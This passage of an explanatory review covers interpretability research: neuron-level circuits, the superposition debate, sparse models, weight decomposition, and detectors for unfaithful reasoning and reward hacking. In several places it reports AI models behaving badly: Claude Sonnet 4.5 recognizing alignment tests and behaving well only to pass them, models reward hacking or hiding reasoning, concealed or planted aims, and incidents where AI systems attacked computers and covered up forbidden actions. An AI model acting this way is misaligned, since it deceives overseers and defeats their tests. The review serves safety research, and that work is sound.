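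$$h_u(x) = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot p_u), \qquad \text{SiLU}(s) = s\,\sigma(s)$$

Here $g_u$ and $p_u$ are the neuron's two input patterns, and $\sigma(s)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $s$ increases. RelP treats $\sigma(s)$ as a constant, so if $s = 2$, SiLU becomes multiplication by about 0.88. What remains is a product of two linear readings. Multiplying each reading by its gradient would credit each of them with the whole product, for a total of twice the neuron's activation, so RelP halves the gradients. A neuron's score is then its activation times the gradient of the output measure $m$:

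$$\text{score}(u) = h_u\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_u}$$

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" rather than "likes". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of the others with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. When they replaced those 200 instead, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made of autoencoder features needed to be about as large.

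The connections between the neurons are harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the preference, even though the task only requires choosing between a singular and a plural verb.

They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons that passed their threshold, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

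The agreement across two models and two kinds of unit is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. It is weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons, and some neurons don't fit their group's name well. According to their automatic descriptions, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need better descriptions and a principled grouping method. Like an attribution graph, the circuit also doesn't explain the attention patterns.

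### The 2026 dispute over superposition

A compact circuit of neurons can still be unreadable if each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the hypothesis was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of such neurons. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced several of those examples.

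In InceptionV1, the image classifier in that study, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If superposition occurs, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata compared versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts. For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has a neuron for each kind.

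Cammarata also now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. In a gated neuron, the reading $x \cdot p_u$ can be negative, so the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it. Because the two cases may have different meanings, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. The audit estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the difference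 doesn't show how much the models have changed.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes most such mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. But recursive generalization also makes the 90% claim harder to refute, because people can usually invent a chain of associations between two topics. Watching the neuron develop during training gives better evidence than finding a link afterwards. Cammarata says the score is only a rough guide.

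The essay drew enthusiasm and strong criticism. *Media Monitor* relays three critical responses from the MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

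Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because researchers could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still understand very little about how millions of them combine to produce an answer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

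### How well neuron descriptions predict

Goodfire published more systematic tests in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

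- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activation token by token from the description. Where the neuron is strongly active, putting these simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

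The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. Even "US states", which is too broad a description for a Colorado neuron, would probably separate passages that activate the neuron from random ones. The simulation is a harder test because it requires the right activation on each token. It also measures a neuron's effect on the model, which few earlier tests of labels did. But it concerns individual neurons, and the errors might add up if descriptions replaced thousands at once.

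Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by which other neurons cause them and which use them. Most neurons have one such group, or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining neurons' outputs. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers only when the neuron is active and doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron simultaneously added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream about 1% of the time or less.

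This helps with labels because an attribution graph has to show how a node affects later nodes as well as when it is active. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A graph for one remembered fact may therefore need many nodes, even if each is readable.

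As with learned features, plausible descriptions are weak evidence without a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

Even if neurons are readable, superposition may still make the links between them hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress extra concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because the stream needs compression more and compressing everywhere would create too much interference. All the neurons communicate through the stream, so if Linsefors is right, the weights between neurons could contain the same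 interference that makes virtual weights between CLT features hard to interpret.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

A full graph with neurons as nodes would have far more nodes than one with CLT features, because many more neurons than features are active on each token. Tigges and colleagues argue that most of these neurons can be ignored. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

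The result comes from one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how it changes with size. The group behind this account tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. The table shows the models without experts:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
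|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many per token.

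At 286,000 neurons per token, a 10-token prompt would involve 2.86 million nodes, more than the 2.35 million CLT features estimated earlier for a 10,000-token prompt. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the CLT fails to reconstruct part of the MLP output. The neuron count also covers all the neurons needed to keep the model's predictions nearly intact, and explaining one answer takes far fewer. Still, the comparison shows that removing the error nodes can make a complete graph much larger.

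The group also questions how broadly the 92.2% figure applies. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons can look specialized because their inputs are already similar. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It was still preparing a test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

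All of these tests used models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the results carry over to those companies' secret architectures, but expects that at least some will.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

A more radical option is to train a model with so few connections that people can follow them. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported doing this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels, or coordinates, of the residual stream, which makes it harder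 for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

To find a circuit, researchers chose a simple task and removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its error on the task below a fixed limit. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron in the first layer is active on any quotation mark, and another neuron's activation is positive for one kind of mark and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

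This explanation includes why the head attends to the opening mark, a step that attribution graphs usually leave out. The head's query and key channels are part of the circuit, and so few of them are connected that a person can see the reason without sorting through tens of thousands of feature pairs.

At a fixed size, removing more weights from a sparse model makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At that ratio, building a readable frontier model this way is not feasible.

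Gao and colleagues also tried to explain models already in use by connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one. They trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. Changing an interpretable channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model could move the ordinary model's output in the expected direction. They call these results preliminary. A bridge is an approximation, so it reintroduces reconstruction error. Mechanistic faithfulness is also in question again, because the sparse model might reach the same activations by different steps.

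### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model but looks for structure in its weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

A matrix can be split into parts called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and the aim is to find one in which only a few subcomponents matter on any given input.

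*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey in 2025, does this by building an ablation test into the training. For each input $x$, a small extra network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, depending on the random number. Training pushes the importances down while requiring the model's output to stay the same, so a subcomponent can get a low importance only if the model works about equally well with or without it.

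The subcomponents have to add up to the model's own weights, which leaves less room than a transcoder does to produce a mechanism that the model lacks. The method can also combine several neurons that work together, or split one that does several jobs. The main limitation has been model size. An earlier version took too much compute and was too unstable to use on much beyond toy models, and the 2025 paper demonstrated the new version on models only slightly larger and more complex. Goodfire has since applied a successor called VPD to a language model. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, and takes this as evidence against superposition there, since superposition would mean more mechanisms than neurons. This inference depends on VPD having found all the mechanisms.

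Researchers can in principle split the query and key matrices in the same way. An attention score would then be a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from each matrix. This is the same kind of sum that makes QK attribution hard to read, and it would be manageable only if very few subcomponents mattered at each position. People or AI systems would still have to work out what each subcomponent means.

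### Aims short of a full decomposition

Neurons can be useful without a complete graph. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text without training a detector. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden.

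Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved in this direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of particular incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less of what they compute.

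## What can a partial explanation establish?

An explanation with large gaps can support some claims about a model and not others. The table illustrates five kinds of claim with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists on this prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas on the way to "Austin" | An intervention that produces a specific, predicted result |
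| The mechanism is necessary | Without the Texas step, the model would not answer "Austin" | Removing the step and checking whether other parts take over |
| The mechanism is sufficient | The Texas step and its links produce "Austin" by themselves | Keeping the circuit and removing everything else |
| The mechanism operates across prompts | The model answers similar questions the same way | Interventions on many prompts, with a count of failures |
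| No other mechanism is at work | Nothing else, such as a concealed aim, affects the answers | An account of everything that could affect them |

### From one prompt to many

Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" features changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model's computation on this prompt includes a step representing the state. Researchers may later find other routes to "Austin", or learn that the step works differently in detail, but neither finding would change the result of the swap. A partial explanation can therefore support the claim that a mechanism exists even when much of the forward pass remains unexplained.

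The experiments are weaker evidence that the step is necessary. The direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin" might be enough to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the step with a negative multiple, which does more than remove it, so the wrong answers that followed don't prove that the model needs it.

The "California" features were sufficient to change the answer, but the rest of the model was still running as usual, including the "say a capital" features and everything the CLT failed to reconstruct. To show that a circuit is sufficient by itself, researchers have to remove everything outside it, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect object circuit. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the output their published diagrams account for, so the diagrams can't show that the circuits in them are sufficient by themselves.

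A claim about many prompts needs a test across many prompts, such as Anthropic's study of harmful framing, which used 129 questions. Suppressing one refusal feature recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost to the framing. The feature evidently matters for most questions of this type, but the model still got about nine of the 129 wrong, and the result might not hold for other kinds of question.

### Why a small gap is enough

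The claim that no other mechanism is at work is about everything researchers have not explained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses between an honest and a misleading answer:

| Contribution to the score | Honest answer | Misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traced features | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Untraced parts | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The traced features supply 89% of the combined scores and favour the honest answer, but the error nodes supply the remaining 11% and make the misleading answer win. A researcher could see this effect, but not what the error nodes represented.

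A concealed aim might also have no effect on the model's responses to the prompts researchers examine. Its features would then be inactive and therefore missing from the graphs. Even a complete account of one forward pass could rule out the aim's influence only for that prompt.

Testing more prompts helps up to a point. If a behaviour occurs on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it on none of $n$ random prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

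$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million prompts.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0% (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

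A search that finds nothing can still make a concealed aim less likely. If the probability of such an aim was $q$ beforehand, and the search finds an existing aim with probability $d$, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose $q$ is 10% and a search finds nothing. Assuming no false alarms, the probability of a concealed aim falls to about 5% if the search detects half of all such aims, and to about 1% if it detects 90% of them. Nobody knows $d$ for attribution graphs. The study of a model with a hidden goal showed that tracing can find a goal researchers already know about. To estimate $d$, one group could plant goals in many models and ask another group to find them, although planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

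### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

A detector needs only a score that differs between good and bad cases. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer, and tests the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Tracing every token of a long piece of reasoning takes too much memory, so the method selects a few tokens per sentence. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where substituting another word would change what follows. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV, an earlier detector that also uses attribution graphs.

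A small neural network then turns each sentence's graph into a vector $x_i$. The method also calculates a second vector $x'_k$ for each sentence by averaging the model's layer-15 activations, which serves as a representation of the written text. It links the sentences in each set according to their order and similarity, and measures how badly the two sets match:

$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,(A_{ij}-A'_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|x_i-x'_k\|^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

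Here $A$ and $A'$ contain the link strengths, $\pi$ pairs sentences from the two sets, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between comparing links and comparing sentences. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the reasoning unfaithful.

| Questions | New detector | Language model judging the text | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | 52.9% | Out of memory |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
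| AQuA (mathematics) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0% | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The new detector's lead over the language-model judge is partly due to training, since Shen and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples, while the judge works from written criteria. CRV is a fairer comparison because it also uses a trained classifier. On TruthfulQA, CRV barely beat a simple test based on paraphrasing the reasoning, which scored 67.8%. The new detector's lead also depends on the measure. On LogicQA, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 60.8, compared with 59.4 for the judge.

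Removing the network that encodes the graphs lowered the detector's accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points, so the graphs contribute something. But people assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, with no independent record of the model's internal steps to check them against. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the detector agrees with the annotators.

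The distance $s$ compares two sets of vectors that both come from inside the model, and training pulls them together for reasoning labelled faithful and pushes them apart for the rest. It therefore doesn't directly measure a mismatch between the text and the computation. A detector trained on TruthfulQA worked almost as well on LogicQA as one trained on LogicQA itself. Transfer to and from the mathematics questions was much worse, with most F1 scores less than half those of detectors trained on the target questions. This suggests that the detector relies partly on features of each subject.

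When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's hint about a cosine, researchers traced the number it used to the hint and confirmed this by changing the hint. The new detector's score could flag a case like that, but wouldn't show where the number came from.

### Predicting errors in code

The classifier that He and colleagues trained on graph statistics ranked a wrong line of code as more suspicious than a correct one 80% of the time in Python, 72% in C++ and 68% in Java. The best of the simpler scores reached 59% for C++ and 58% for Java. The classifier does better than chance but would be hard to use in practice, because to catch 95% of the wrong Python lines it would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones.

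None of the simpler scores came from a method trained on labelled code. A more informative baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels but given only basic facts such as a line's position in the program, because the labels partly reflect position. The original classifier's score rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as Python programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He et al. attribute this to richer internal activity for longer programs, but line position could also explain it.

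The researchers also tested a possible cause of one error. While writing a binary search, the model produced `high = mid`, which can make the program loop forever. When they set one feature to zero, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. This is evidence that the feature contributed to the error on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the classifier's statistics detect the same mechanism in other programs.

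A score can predict errors without describing their cause if the score and the errors both depend on something else. Suppose hard problems activate more features and also lead to more mistakes. Counting active features would then help predict mistakes, but switching off the extra features might not prevent any. The prediction would also fail wherever the relationship between feature count and mistakes changed. A similar change may have occurred when He and colleagues tested their classifier on a different programming language.

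A good predictor may be enough for monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating. It also describes probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that detect this signal in real time. The probes can be useful even if the signal doesn't cause the cheating. But researchers who want to prevent the cheating by changing the model need to know its cause.

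### The dispute over full reverse engineering

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that training can give models tendencies nobody intended, such as deceiving people or seeking power, and that these are hard to detect. He wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027 (Gülen, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, 2025). Researchers could meet this goal without completely explaining the model, but they would need to know how often a detector misses a problem.

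Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer did. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that September that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

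In a May 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to explain AI models mechanistically is misguided. They doubted that anyone could reduce such complex systems to an explanation a person can grasp, and preferred to study their larger-scale patterns. This argument applies mainly to complete explanations, because a model too complex to explain in full can still contain a step, like the one for Texas, that researchers can find and test.

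In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from complete reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the field's progress towards the larger goal, and they point to reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing and to self-repair, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now also work through long conversations and use outside tools, so an explanation of one forward pass covers less of what matters.

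Their experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the decision. They had spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, their prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, autoencoder features did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

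Nanda and colleagues still value autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model recognizes a name. They accept that full reverse engineering might succeed with more time, but see it as one of several approaches worth trying. They want researchers to judge every approach by its results on measurable tasks, such as finding a goal planted in a model.

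A partial explanation can help investigators learn what led a model to act as it did in a particular case, because they can show that a mechanism was present without ruling out every other one. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team explained its shift to near-term safety work. Lindsey cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example of a model that can solve more problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

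Others think the field is giving up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take extra effort but are judged by the same measures as methods that never look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that scientists can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

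Cammarata is more optimistic about the original project. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study a network directly and have AI agents run many experiments to test explanations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

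Defenders of full reverse engineering can point out that good detectors, however many there are, provide no evidence that other mechanisms are absent. This is a reason to want a complete explanation, but it doesn't make one more feasible.

### Tools used alongside tracing

Researchers also use other tools, which answer narrower questions than an attribution graph does:

| Tool | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
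|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Which steps led to this token? | What the error nodes contain and, without QK attribution, why heads attended where they did |
| Jacobian lens | Which concepts does the model represent at this layer? | What produced them, and whether the answer depends on them |
| Natural language autoencoder | What might this activation represent, in words? | Which parts of the description are accurate |
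| Activation oracle | What is the answer to a specific question about an activation? | Whether that answer is accurate |
| Probe | Is a known warning sign present? | Whether the sign causes the behaviour |
| Steering vector | How does behaviour change when researchers strengthen or weaken a concept? | Which internal steps produce the change |

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a quick way to look for concepts that a model represents but doesn't write down. Anthropic introduced it in 2026. For each layer $\ell$, researchers calculate Jacobians, which show how later parts of the model respond to small changes at that layer. They do this at many token positions and take the average:

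$$\bar J_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_{\ell}^{(n)}$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix gives a list of tokens that indicate what the activation represents. For the Dallas prompt, a useful list from a middle layer would include "Texas", which the model never outputs.

An average can hide differences between contexts. If an activation pushes towards a word in half of the sampled texts and equally strongly away from it in the other half, the effects cancel and the word disappears from the list. Some positions are also so noisy that they spoil the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model used in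 its reasoning.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that text. The training rewards text that helps with reconstruction, whether or not it is true or easy to understand. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the first copy can make things up, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

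For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Repeating such tests on models with many different planted aims would show how often a search misses one.
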